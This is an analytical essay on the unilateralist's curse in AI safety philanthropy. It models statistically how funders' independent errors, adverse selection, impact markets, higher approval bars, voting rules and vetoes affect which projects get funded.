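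He knew too little biology to judge the proposals in that field, so he assembled a committee from an ex-girlfriend who worked in biotech, two of her friends, a commenter on his blog, and someone he had once met at a party. They turned out to be good at judging the proposals. One was a semi-professional grantmaker in biology, and another knew that an obscure laboratory in Kazakhstan had already investigated one applicant's problem.

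The five evaluators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Alexander's own uninformed guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15.

These figures translate roughly into the model's terms if each evaluator's rating is a project's true value plus an independent error, and all five evaluators are equally accurate. A correlation of 0.55 then means that 55 percent of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between projects and 45 percent from error. The standard deviation of the errors is √(0.45/0.55), or about 0.9 times that of the true values. If the borderline project is average, such an evaluator would approve 87 percent of projects whose true value is one standard deviation above the line and 13 percent of those one below. So 84 and 16 percent are plausible figures for a knowledgeable reader.

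By the same calculation, Alexander's errors on biology were nearly five times as large as the real differences between projects. A refusal based on his guesses alone would have lowered a 50 percent chance only to about 42 percent. A new donor should therefore want to know who read the proposal as well as which fund turned it down. The calculation overstates the experts' accuracy if they shared a bias, because they would then agree even when they were wrong.

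On three proposals, one evaluator gave the highest possible rating and another gave the lowest. Some of these were ordinary scientific disagreements. In others, one evaluator was excited about what a project would let people do with viruses, and another pointed out that those uses included bioterrorism. If that is typical, experts may disagree most about the projects with the greatest downside risk, and a donor who consults only one expert could come away with either a very high or a very low opinion of such a project.

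The committee could also be right about the science and miss other warning signs. It recommended a project that had once received money from a start-up incubator. When Alexander mentioned the project to Misha, a friend who invested his own money in start-ups, Misha asked why the team needed a grant, since this incubator was known for funding its teams well. An impressive executive named in the older reports was also missing from the recent ones. Misha thought the simplest explanation was that something had gone wrong and the incubator had lost faith. He had inferred a refusal from public documents and may have been mistaken, but none of the biologists had thought to ask why the team needed a grant.

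Approvals were hard to interpret too. Some applicants told Alexander that a famous donor had paid for part of their project and wanted them to find the rest elsewhere. Others asked for any amount he could spare, so that they could tell much richer donors that he was backing them. That alarmed him, because a small grant he wasn't sure about might lead those donors to give far more than he had.

AI safety had plenty of money at the time. The Long-Term Future Fund offered to pay for every good AI proposal Alexander received, and another person then offered to take the ones the fund didn't want.

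This second donor's offer exposed them to adverse selection. In the example with 100 proposals, the first funder leaves behind 8 good projects and 42 bad ones. A second donor who reads these just as carefully will approve about 7 of the good ones and 7 of the bad ones. If a bad project does as much harm as a good one does good, the second donor achieves nothing overall. If the bad projects only waste money, the second donor may still be well worth having, because the field gets 7 good projects it would otherwise have lost. Whether the offer was sensible or reckless therefore depends on whether the projects the fund had been refusing were harmful or only wasteful.

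### Advice to a new grantmaker

Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, calls adverse selection "extremely important" and describes it as mostly the winner's curse. He recommends checking with the grantmakers and experts who might know something. This won't always be enough, because some of what they know may be secret, and explaining the rest may take longer than the grant is worth.

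He also warns that applicants choose what to tell a funder and that a few will mislead on purpose. Funders who never risk being fooled will miss some great projects, but being easily fooled attracts people who want to exploit it. One of his precautions is not to reward people who hold back an opportunity until it is urgent. Urgency also matters for adverse selection, because a donor who must decide by Friday has no time to call the funders who said no.

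Some donors try to fund only projects that nobody else will support, so that their money always makes a difference. Stein-Perlman considers this generally uncooperative. It also guarantees the worst possible selection of projects, as with the donor who took the Long-Term Future Fund's rejects.

He thinks most of a grantmaker's value comes from finding or creating excellent projects. Moving $1 million from a project that just meets the funder's standard to one ten times as good adds as much value as spending another $9 million on projects that just meet it. Moving it to one that is one and a half times as good adds as much as spending another $500,000. A project that the funder thought up and commissioned also hasn't been turned down by other funders. But other people may have considered the same idea and quietly dropped it, so the ordinary form of the curse still applies.

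When there are too few evaluators for the number of proposals, he would fund some after very little investigation, because checking everything carefully leaves good projects unfunded. He makes an exception for projects that might do serious harm. In a comment on *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, he gave a rule of thumb for small grants, which is that a funder should pay for a project if it is in their area, seems great, and could hardly turn out worse than burning the money. He added that the share of small opportunities with substantial downside risk is probably larger in his own area than in the questioner's. The legislative briefings don't meet the conditions of his rule, at least until the new donor has made some calls.

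Stein-Perlman says many of the points in his post come from reasoning rather than experience. Someone who had been a grantmaker for two and a half years replied that the post was a useful guide to how many AI safety grantmakers think. The post is therefore decent evidence of what those grantmakers believe about adverse selection, but much weaker evidence that acting on those beliefs leads to better grants.

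### Paying for successes afterwards

If it is so hard to predict which projects will work, funders could pay for them after they succeed, which is called retroactive funding. In an impact market, investors cover the cost at the start and receive certificates, which are shares in the credit for whatever the project achieves. If the project succeeds, a charitable funder buys the certificates and the investors make a profit; otherwise, they lose their money. Alexander liked the idea because recognising success is easier than predicting it.

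Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, pointed out that a certificate can't be worth less than nothing, so the certificates of a disastrous project are worth the same as those of a project with no effect. Investors therefore profit if a project turns out well, but lose no more if it does harm than if it has no effect.

The graduate's briefings have a 15 percent chance of an outcome worth $400,000. If a charitable funder would later pay that full value, the certificates are worth $60,000 on average, and investors who put in $20,000 can expect a profit of $40,000. If the project also has a 5 percent chance of doing $1 million of damage, it leaves the world $10,000 worse off on average, but the investors' expected profit is still $40,000. That profit would be the same even if the chance of damage were 20 percent and the average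 loss to the world were $160,000.

The ordinary curse arises only when at least one person overrates the project, but in an impact market every investor could agree that the briefings do more harm than good and still want to pay for them. Ofer argued in the discussion under the post that adverse selection makes this worse, because the projects that happen only because of the market are those that every ordinary funder has declined.

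The best-known fix is for charitable funders to pay no more than a project seemed worth at the start, however well it turned out. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that funders would all follow this rule. Some would follow the simpler rule of buying whatever they liked. The price of a certificate depends on the most generous buyer anyone expects, so careful funders can't do much to lower it. And once a risky project has succeeded, people tend to overestimate how good a bet it was at the start.

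Commenters suggested other fixes. Project founders could put down a deposit and lose it if a funder later judged the project harmful, but someone would have to decide in advance how large a deposit each project needed. Founders could instead buy insurance that pays for any damage, but they would have to buy it at the start, when few of them expect to sell certificates. Betting against bad projects doesn't work. If certificates have a 10 percent chance of being worth $1 million, they are worth $100,000 today, and anyone who bets on a lower price because the project is dangerous will lose money on average.

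The most interesting reply was that limited companies have the same flaw. Their investors profit from success but aren't liable for a catastrophe, and most countries accept this because it encourages new ventures. Cotton-Barratt answered that a start-up normally grows if it is useful and stops if it isn't, and people it harms can sue. He worried more about actions whose effects last even if nobody continues or expands the work. The briefings and the publication of a sensitive idea are actions of this kind, while a free online course is much more like a start-up.

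Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also applied the unilateralist's curse to the markets themselves, and asked that nobody launch one without at least weak agreement among effective altruists. A team that had already launched one replied that prize contests have long carried the same incentive without routinely causing catastrophes. The team added that it could remove a dangerous project or shut down the whole site. Ofer still worried that a small, supervised market might lead to a large one that nobody could shut down.

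Alexander largely accepted the objection. He thought charitable funders could consider possible harms when they bought certificates, or the market could refuse to list dangerous projects, but he admitted that both need the expert judgement that impact markets were supposed to make unnecessary. Hypercerts' *Retrospective funding*, which documents a system for such certificates, goes further, advising against retrospective funding wherever a significant negative impact is possible, because an open system can't impose penalties afterwards. Funders who follow that advice can pay for textbooks retrospectively, but not for approaches to legislators.

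So far the markets have been too small to do much damage. *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* describes the first test by Astral Codex Ten and Manifold Markets, in which the organisers promised at least $20,000 for forecasting projects. Investors backed 18 projects, some of which collapsed, losing their investors all the money they had put in. *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* says that applicants who didn't get a direct grant in the 2024 round of ACX Grants could offer their projects on an impact market instead. Investors in that round were therefore choosing from proposals that Alexander and his evaluators had already passed over.

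Manifund, which began as an attempt to create impact markets, says in *What happened to impact markets?* that its plan to prove the idea through small tests "didn't pan out" because the benefits at that scale didn't justify the added complexity. It still regards such markets as the best way to coordinate philanthropy at large scale, but nobody signed up when its co-founder proposed a conference session on them in 2026.

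Funders can score their past grants in the same one-sided way even without a market. *When you donate can matter more than where* explains how Manifund valued its Timaeus grant. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20 percent of the funding of Timaeus's successor, which came to 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023. A grant that put officials off the subject would have scored zero by this method, the same as one that paid for a report nobody read.

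## Ways to correct for the curse before funding or starting

Scoring a harmful grant as zero can't discourage anyone from making it, so funders need to correct for the curse before they pay. Under the principle of conformity, people act alone, or block others alone, just rarely enough to remove the bias. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to achieve this. In the collective deliberation model, people share their evidence and reasoning. In the meta-rationality model, each person adjusts their own estimate for what the others probably think. In the moral deference model, people keep their own opinions but let a rule or the group decide what happens.

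These corrections need very different amounts of communication. A new donor who knows nobody in the field can use some of them, while others need several funders to agree on a procedure in advance.

### A higher bar

Suppose N funders use the same bar T, and each approves a project only if their own estimate of its value is above T. In the simple model of the curse, T is zero.

Raising the bar a little changes the outcome only when the highest estimate in the group lies between the old bar and the new one. One funder's estimate is then right at the bar and everyone else's is below it. If projects in that position do harm on average, the group gains by raising the bar, and if they do good on average, it loses. The best bar is therefore the one at which they are worth nothing on average:

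E(V* | my estimate is T and the other N − 1 are below T) = 0.

To get a number out of this, one has to assume how good projects usually are. Bostrom and colleagues assume that true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that errors do too. Each possible true value v then gets a weight proportional to

φ(v) × φ(T − v) × Φ(T − v)^(N−1),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below it. The first factor is how common projects of value v are. The second is how likely this funder is to arrive at an estimate of T for such a project, and the third is the chance that all the others arrive at something lower.

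Setting the weighted average of v to zero gives a bar of 0.54 for two funders, about 1 for four, and about 1.5 for ten. With four funders, one who has an estimate of 1 and ignores the others should expect a true value of only 0.5, because half the variation in estimates is error. Taking into account that the other three estimates are all below 1 lowers the expected value to zero.

For the graduate's briefings, one unit in the model was one percentage point in the chance of poisoning the well, and a lone funder's limit was 4 percent. If the same assumptions about spread hold, a funder who is one of four should approve the briefings only if it estimates that chance at below 3 percent, and a funder who is one of ten only if it estimates it at below 2.5 percent.

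The bar works best if everyone uses it. If one of two funders ignores it and approves any project it rates above zero, the other's best bar rises from 0.54 to 0.84, because a refusal from a funder with such a low bar is stronger evidence against the project. The careful funder also achieves less by refusing, because the other will fund many of the projects it refuses anyway. Bostrom and colleagues note that the value of a real project is seldom given as a single number, which makes an exact bar hard to apply.

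*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* offers simpler versions for people who can't consult anyone. They can require more confidence than usual that the project is good, require a higher estimated value, or be more averse to risk, though the essay acknowledges that this gives little guidance on how far to go. Its better suggestion is to assume that one's own decision makes the difference when judging a project, which is the reasoning behind the formula above. A footnote says this approach may need adjusting when several people's actions matter only in combination, as they would if three funders each paid a third of the graduate's costs.

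### An imaginary vote

Another of the paper's rules is to go ahead only if you think most of the people who could carry out the project would vote for it. This rule also doesn't require contacting them.

Taken literally, though, the rule doesn't help a funder who knows nothing about the others. If good and bad projects are equally common, a favourable estimate is a reason to think that the project is good, and so that most other people will like it. The funder will therefore imagine the others saying yes whenever they would have said yes themselves. The rule helps only if the funder knows something about how the others think, or knows that they themselves tend to be enthusiastic. Bostrom and colleagues set a similar condition, that the people most in favour have to realise they are at the optimistic end.

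A funder often knows something about how others would vote. A regrantor who approved eight of the last ten proposals, when colleagues approved three of the same ten, can reasonably suppose that a proposal they only mildly favor would lose a vote. If three of the five people able to brief the graduate's legislature have written that it is too early to approach politicians, anyone can guess the result of a vote without calling them.

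It is less obvious who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case where two of the three people able to act favour acting, but almost all of the millions affected oppose it. They also point out that some people can't carry out a project because they thought it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. For example, a policy researcher who decided years ago not to approach this legislature has no contacts there today. Counting only the votes of people with contacts would exclude that researcher's judgement and bias the result towards the project's supporters.

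The paper also considers excluding some people. If four countries agree to abide by a vote on cooling the planet and a fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result, it seems unfair to let the fifth influence the other four. A funder who has already promised the graduate the money is in much the same position.

### Asking other people

Asking people what they think is much better than imagining it, if they will answer. If five funders with independent errors average their estimates, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to 0.45. They would then fund a project worth −1 only about 1 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent when any of them can act alone.

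Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people can't disagree if they start from the same prior beliefs and each one's conclusion is common knowledge among them. But real funders start from different beliefs, and Bostrom and colleagues observe that people often still disagree after everyone has heard all the facts and had a chance to argue. Consultation also takes time, and it may leak a sensitive idea.

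The choice of reviewers matters. Armstrong describes how researchers who were making flu viruses more dangerous in the laboratory responded to critics by relying on internal reviews, reviewers with priorities close to their own, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. He saw no reason to expect these normal tools of scientific safety to cope with a small chance of an enormous accident. A funder who checks the graduate's plan with two friends from the same fellowship is doing something similar. A former legislative aide who doesn't care about AI would probably notice more problems.

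80,000 Hours' rule is to ask informed people in the field about the project and drop it if "a significant minority" expect it to have a significant negative impact. Some people will always think a project won't achieve much, so the rule doesn't count that opinion, especially from people who haven't thought about the project for long.

A funder who consults others about a project should ask "would this do damage?" rather than "do you like it?" Suppose five people assess a project, at least one wants to go ahead, and the project stops if two or more object. If anyone who estimates its value below zero counts as objecting, a project worth +1 survives only 82 percent of the time. If only those with an estimate below −1 count, it survives 99.5 percent of the time. But a project worth −1 then gets through 15 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent under the first rule.

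Advisers can also red team an estimate, which means looking for mistakes in it without making their own estimate. The digital minds essay suggests checking the inputs, looking for missing considerations, trying a second method, and imagining that the project has failed and asking why. In its example, ten organisations each judge wrongly 10 percent of the time. It supposes that internal red teaming cuts this error rate to 7 percent and that outside critics cut it to 3. The chance that all ten avoid the mistake then rises from 35 percent to 48 percent with internal red teaming alone, and to 74 percent with outside critics. The essay assumes these improvements and doesn't measure them, but the direction is plausible, since outsiders are less attached to the idea.

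Talking also makes bargains possible. In another of the essay's examples, one organisation wants to start an AI rights movement and another wants to lobby Congress. Each thinks the other's plan would wreck its own, and both would rather work patiently with technical experts than see the two campaigns run at once, so they can agree to do that instead. Similarly, the graduate might agree to stay away from the legislature for a year in exchange for a paid position in an established policy team. Two organisations that disagree about the facts can make such a deal without first settling who is right. Two with somewhat different aims can also make one if both prefer the compromise to what would otherwise happen.

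### Leaving the decision to a group or a named person

People who still disagree after talking can agree on who decides. Bostrom and colleagues first suggest deferring to existing laws and customs, if those would remove the bias. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals made a legally non-binding agreement to screen papers for material open to misuse and to seek outside advice on whether to publish them.

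A group can also set up a new procedure. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when they met at the Asilomar conference and agreed on guidelines for continuing. A field that agreed to pause its approaches to legislators would also need to set a date to meet and agree on rules for resuming them.

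If there isn't time for a conference, the group can take a majority vote, which is simpler. An arbitrary rule also helps somewhat. In the paper's example, the tallest person able to act decides alone and everyone else holds back. This removes the group's bias because height has nothing to do with optimism. But it doesn't protect against the tallest person's own mistakes, and Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt it.

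The table compares these rules for five funders whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Chance of funding a project worth −1 | Chance of funding a project worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may fund | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any one may fund, but each uses the best bar for five (1.13) | 8% | 95% |
| Any one may fund, but only if two independent readers there both approve | 12% | 99.8% |
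| One named funder decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| The five average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

The named funder does badly here because all five funders are equally accurate. If the named funder's errors were half as large as everyone else's, the figures would be 2 and 98 percent, slightly better than the majority vote. So it would make sense for funders to leave decisions about legislatures to whichever of them has worked in a legislature, and decisions about student groups to someone else.

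The rule with two readers looks like the best trade-off, because funders can adopt it without talking to each other and it loses hardly any good projects, though it requires ten judgements instead of five. The readers also have to be independent, and two colleagues at one fund often aren't. If half the variance in their errors comes from something they share, the chance that one of the five funders backs the harmful project rises from 12 to 28 percent. Having the second reader write down a score before seeing the first reader's can help keep the second opinion useful.

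### How funders decide in practice

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, which pays mainly for research on preventing vast suffering caused by advanced AI, decides by a simple majority of its three managers. In 2021 the managers disagreed about the merit of a line of research on bargaining between AI systems, but still granted $251,060 for work on it at the University of Michigan because they concluded it was a bet worth taking.

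A majority vote among three managers protects well against one manager's enthusiasm. It would approve a project worth −1 about 7 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a single manager. But if five separate funds all used this rule, at least one would approve the project 30 percent of the time, because the most optimistic fund would still decide whether it went ahead. Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws have the same problem, since the country with the most favourable view of a project will permit it.

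The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) chose 23 grants totalling $923,150 that spring by "a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion". One of these grants shows that discussion can lead a fund to support a project as well as reject one. Oliver Habryka, then a manager of the fund, recommended $30,000 for a doctoral student working on ways to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka admired how the student worked but thought the research direction was unlikely to achieve much. He wrote that he would probably not have recommended the grant, or not one of that size, if other researchers whose judgement he trusted hadn't been excited about it.

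The Long-Term Future Fund later adopted a formula. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was high enough. The fund once gave the cut-off as 2.9, up from 2.0 to 2.5 in earlier years. That rule ended when the fund closed, but some of its managers also work at the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, which has nearly the same rule. *Our grantmaking process* describes the ARM Fund's cut-off as likely to be between 2.5 and 3.

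This combines two of the remedies, because averaging dampens individual errors and the cut-off is well above zero. The managers presumably set it that high mostly because money is limited, but it also protects against harm. However, the other managers read the first one's assessment before they score, so their errors are not independent. An average can also hide one manager's warning that a project is harmful. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and −3 average 3 and clear a cut-off of 2.9, while four scores of 2 fail even though no manager thinks the project is harmful. The ARM Fund also tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of large downsides. It worries mainly about work that speeds up AI progress and work that makes dangerous AI look safe.

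The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process is closer to letting any one person decide. In the version the Fund describes (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), six "recommenders" each stated how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant. An algorithm then cycled through the recommenders, each time giving money to the applicant that recommender valued most. Recommenders discuss applications, so someone who favors a project will hear objections to it, but they can still direct money to it if they aren't persuaded.

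For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to have six recommenders on its main track and three on each of two others, all able to assess any eligible application. To be sure of being assessed, an applicant first needs a small "speculation grant", which a trusted individual approves. An individual like the graduate would also need a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that receives the money on their behalf. The sponsor also reviews the project before any recommender does.

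Limited budgets make this process more cautious than it sounds, because recommenders don't fund everything that seems better than nothing. If each of six recommenders has only enough money for projects that look worth at least +1, a project worth −1 has a 13 percent chance of getting funded. If they had enough money to fund everything that looked better than zero, the chance would be 65 percent. If the expected money from employees of AI companies arrives, it will remove much of this protection unless the recommenders deliberately keep their standards up.

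*Lightcone Commons* gives the platform's first principle as "You fund what you value the most", and funders who like the same project share its cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. The platform runs on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The closing fund planned for its old managers to direct most of its remaining money, up to about $2.8 million, mainly through the platform's first round. A good part of the money that donors gave to a fund with an averaging rule may therefore be distributed under a rule that favours enthusiasts.

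EA Funds has not announced a voting rule for the successor fund, but the fund has a single full-time head, which makes it more like a named decider. Manifund is moving further towards individual choice. It hopes to raise $2 million and give regrantors $50,000 each, enough for 40 of them, according to *Who we'd like as regrantors*. A small budget limits how much money one regrantor can waste, but a regrantor with $50,000 could still pay for the graduate's briefings twice over.

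### Conditions instead of a refusal

A funder who worries about a project can often change it. 80,000 Hours thinks running a few university events needs little vetting, but advocating a major change in government policy needs a lot, along with honest advice from experts on whether the person is right for it. It generally recommends working in a field for one to three years before leading anything high-stakes. The graduate has spent no time in politics, so the obvious first condition for funding is an experienced adviser.

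In 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $26,250 for a one-day meeting on biological risks for people in the Bay Area's biotech industry and amateur biologists. The subject is full of information hazards, and the fund put the organiser in touch with experienced people in biosecurity who could help the event go well.

For the briefings, the adviser could be the retired parliamentary clerk. With a 5 percent chance of poisoning the well, the grant was worth −$10,000. If the clerk charged $2,000 to rehearse the presentation and sit in on the meetings, and this halved the risk, the grant would be worth $13,000. The funder should pay the clerk directly, because the clerk has to be free to say that the briefings should stop, which is harder if the graduate pays the fee.

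A pilot is the other natural condition. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* mentions that a small seed grant can let an unproven organisation run for long enough to show whether it deserves more. Say the graduate gets $4,000 to brief one office, and the other $16,000 only if that goes well. Suppose also that:

- a bad first meeting costs the field $100,000 instead of $1 million, because staff talk but most offices have not met the graduate;
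- the pilot reveals the problem in 80 percent of the cases where the full programme would have poisoned the well;
- it wrongly stops the programme in 10 percent of the other cases.

False alarms reduce the expected benefit from $60,000 to $54,000. The expected harm falls from $50,000 to $14,000, and the average cost is about $18,000, so the grant is now worth roughly $22,000. These figures are invented, but the pilot doesn't have to be very good, since the grant would break even if the first meeting revealed only a third of the bad cases.

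Even that may be hard. Staff are usually polite to visitors, and a graduate who needs the second payment has a reason to report that everything went well. The funder could ask a friendly member of staff directly, or have the clerk do it. A pilot also doesn't help when the first step does all the harm, such as publishing a dangerous idea.

Paying in stages works on the same principle over a longer period. The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund gave one researcher £12,000 for three months, then renewed the grant twice for six months at £24,000 each time. In 2020 it gave $47,409 to Animal Ethics for work on the suffering of wild animals. The fund's managers saw a risk of accidental harm if activists took up the subject uncooperatively, for instance by calling for the destruction of rainforests. They found the group careful about this, but decided to examine whether to fund such work at all before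 considering another grant. Without such a pause, funders can easily treat a first grant as a reason to make the next.

Limits on publicity address a different part of the risk. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who are in doubt share their work privately with a chosen group. The graduate could agree not to give interviews, post about the meetings or publish the slides for six months. This would keep a bad meeting from becoming a news story, but it wouldn't change the impression made on the staff who attend, and they are the most important audience here. They might also be suspicious of a visitor who wanted the meeting kept secret, so it is better for the graduate to promise not to seek attention than to promise secrecy.

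Using a different name for a project can also limit how much its failures harm the rest of the field. EA Funds chose a new name for the Long-Term Future Fund's successor partly for a related reason. The departing manager thought that the old fund's record belonged to particular people, and that a new team should build a reputation and "be judged on it". Similarly, the graduate could present the briefings as one person's work, avoid claiming to speak for AI safety researchers, and leave the names of established organisations off the slides. The graduate should still say who is paying. If staff later found out that a disguised AI safety project had briefed them, they would have much more reason to distrust the next visitor than if the presentation had only been dull.

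The curse gives conditional offers an advantage over refusals. Under the earlier assumptions about funders' errors, if one of seven funders turns the graduate down, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of the other six will pay for the original plan. The refusal is then worth about −$6,500 to the world. An offer to fund the pilot is worth about $22,000 if the graduate accepts it and stops looking for money elsewhere. For that to happen, the offer has to come before another funder's unconditional one, and BlueDot answers requests of this size in five days on average.

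## How caution blocks good projects

A fund could require all its managers to agree before it pays for a project, to guard against one manager's enthusiasm. The 2022 EA Forum introduction to the curse gives a hypothetical example of a funding proposal that needs unanimous agreement. This requirement would create a spoiler case, in which any one manager can block a project, and good projects would fail because somebody underrated them.

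The formula for the curse needs only a change of sign. If a project's true value V* is positive and errors are symmetric, one reviewer approves with probability F(V*), so the chance that at least one of N reviewers blocks the project is

1 − F(V*)^N.

If errors have a standard deviation of 1, three reviewers stop a project worth +1 in 40 percent of cases, and five stop it in 58 percent.

| True value | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers | Ten reviewers |
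|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 31% | 67% | 84% | 98% |
| +1 | 16% | 40% | 58% | 82% |
| +2 | 2% | 7% | 11% | 21% |
| +3 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Under a unanimity rule, an excellent project usually gets approved, but only if reviewers roughly agree about how good it is. Opinions probably vary most about the first project of its kind, because reviewers have nothing similar to compare it with, so the rule is most likely to block new kinds of projects.

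Requiring unanimity adds little protection relative to the good projects it blocks. In a group of five, replacing majority vote with unanimity lowers the chance of funding a project worth −1 from 3 percent to about 0.01 percent, but it also lowers the chance of funding a project worth +1 from 97 percent to 42 percent.

Good projects are lost mainly when one person's veto covers the whole field, because otherwise the applicant can apply elsewhere. Suppose five independent funds each have three reviewers, and any reviewer can block a grant from their own fund. At least one fund then pays for a project worth +1 in 99 percent of cases, and for a project worth −1 in only 2 percent. This works about as well as having five funders average their estimates, but it takes fifteen independent judgements, which are hard to get in a small field.

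People who hold a veto can also use it sparingly, for the same reason that people who can act alone should raise their bar. Bostrom and colleagues advise each veto holder to assume that their own estimate is the lowest in the group. Each of five reviewers should then block only projects they rate below −1.13, just as each of five funders should fund only projects they rate above +1.13. With this rule, the panel stops only 8 percent of projects worth +1 and still stops 95 percent of projects worth −1. Reviewers should therefore not block the graduate's briefings merely because they wouldn't have funded them.

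### When advice becomes a veto

AI safety funds mostly decide by majority, average score or individual choice, so formal vetoes are rare, but informal ones are easy to create by accident. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022), a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, called this problem the "bureaucrat's curse", a name he credited to the grantmaker Nick Beckstead. When someone asks for feedback on a plan and one person objects strongly, he wrote, it "feels irresponsible to go ahead anyway, even in cases where you should".

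The effect gets worse as people consult more widely. Suppose a project is worth +1, and an adviser objects strongly only if they rate it below −1, which happens about 2.3 percent of the time. With five advisers, the chance of at least one strong objection is 11 percent. With twenty, it is 37 percent. If the founder posts the plan on a forum and a hundred people read it carefully, the chance is 90 percent. A founder who treats one strong objection as decisive will abandon nearly every good plan that gets a large enough audience.

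The number of objections is much more informative. A project worth +1 should draw strong objections from about two of the hundred readers, and a project worth −1 from about fifty. But people who like a plan often don't reply, so the founder may see two angry comments and not know how many readers approved. The founder would solve this by asking ten named people for an answer and counting the favourable answers too.

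MacAskill recommended following the median view instead of the most optimistic or most pessimistic one. He thought people in effective altruism were generally too cautious, and he had seen some of them use the curse to argue against competition, as though each organisation should have a monopoly. He also pointed out that people get public criticism for what they do badly, but hardly ever for failing to start an organisation.

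That last point applies to funders too. If a fund refuses the graduate, no legislative aide will write to complain about the briefings that didn't happen, and the fund will learn nothing from the refusal. A reckless funder sees some of its failures, but an overcautious one rarely finds out what good the projects it refused would have done, so excessive caution can last for years without anyone noticing.

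MacAskill was writing in May 2022, when FTX seemed to have brought the movement an enormous fortune. He used Sam Bankman-Fried's wealth to show that earlier estimates of the value of outreach had been too low, and he thought the community was managing the risk of harm "pretty well". FTX's collapse six months later undermined that reassurance, but his argument about vetoes doesn't depend on it. The collapse is a reason to check donors, but it hardly shows that a single objection should stop a reading group.

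He also claimed that the harmful projects he had heard of mostly came from people who were seeking power or didn't care what others thought, while those who worried about acting unilaterally got feedback quickly and changed course. If he is right, warnings about the curse mainly restrain the people who need them least. But this claim is harder to assess, because he named no cases and it is one well-connected person's impression.

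In *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, Davis (2020) applied the same reasoning to censorship. An author who publishes a post that everyone else considers dangerous acts unilaterally. But if any one of several advance readers can stop publication, the most worried reader acts unilaterally too. Davis suspected that people sometimes cited the curse when they really wanted to protect some group's power, though he acknowledged that he might be "uniquely paranoid".

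One commenter replied that the original paper already covers vetoes, and that the advance readers could vote. Another distinguished vetoes that prevent an action from those that only make it less convenient. If a member of the Security Council vetoes a resolution, a separate coalition can often act anyway. If a forum rejects a post, its author can publish it elsewhere, and an applicant can try another fund, as long as that fund doesn't consult the same person.

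Davis thought the forum's voting system might be a good enough check, since users would quickly vote down a harmful post. Voting works against a bad argument, but readers can copy somebody's home address before the votes arrive. Experts may also recognise a danger that ordinary readers miss, and explaining the danger publicly could spread it further. A single veto is therefore easier to defend for an information hazard than for a student group.

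### When several funders share one opinion

Suppose the graduate applies to five funders, and all of them ask the same former official whether the briefings are a good idea. The briefings are worth +1, but the official wrongly advises against them 16 percent of the time. When that happens, all five funders refuse, and the graduate has nobody left to ask. If the five had judged independently, each with the same error rate, all of them would have refused only about one time in 10,000.

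This matters even when the funders rely only partly on the same adviser. If half the variance in their errors comes from a common source, all five refuse the good project 1.5 percent of the time, which is still rare but about 150 times the chance for independent funders.

Relying on one adviser does reduce the chance that somebody funds a project worth −1, from 58 percent to 16 percent. Letting one named funder decide for everyone involves the same tradeoff, but funders who share an adviser may not realise they are making it, because they may think they are giving five separate opinions.

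Funders who learn about each other's refusals can end up in a similar position even if they all reason well. Suppose projects worth +1 and −1 are equally common, and funders read a proposal one after another, knowing who has already refused it. After two refusals, a third funder who likes the proposal should still put the chance that it is good at only 16 percent. The third funder therefore refuses whatever its own impression, and so does everyone after it. If the first two funders both misjudge a good project, which happens 2.5 percent of the time, no one ever funds it.

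A sixth donor might then see five refusals and treat them as five pieces of evidence, although only the first two funders' impressions had any effect. Sharing refusals is still worthwhile on these numbers, because it cuts the chance that a bad project gets funded from 58 to 29 percent. But the calculation assumes that the first two funders refused because they disliked the project. If they had run out of money instead, later funders would be copying refusals that had nothing to do with the project's merits, which is another reason to ask why a funder refused.

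AI safety has so few grantmakers that their caution can block good projects. According to Hazell, a few dozen grantmakers together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. MacAskill said in 2022 that all the major funders closely communicated and coordinated, which he meant as reassurance about harmful projects. The same coordination could make it harder for a founder with an unusual but good idea to get funding.

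### Would conformity have been good advice in the past?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that it isn't clear whether following their principle of conformity in the past would have made the world better. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks and dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" uses Daniel Ellsberg as its main example. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do no good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those colleagues and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

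The paper's replies vary in quality. One is that memory may be selective. Unilateral successes may have been rarer than failures but more spectacular, so people remember Ellsberg and forget the many leaks that only did damage. This is plausible, though nobody has counted the cases. The possible bias also makes a list of heroes poor evidence for either side.

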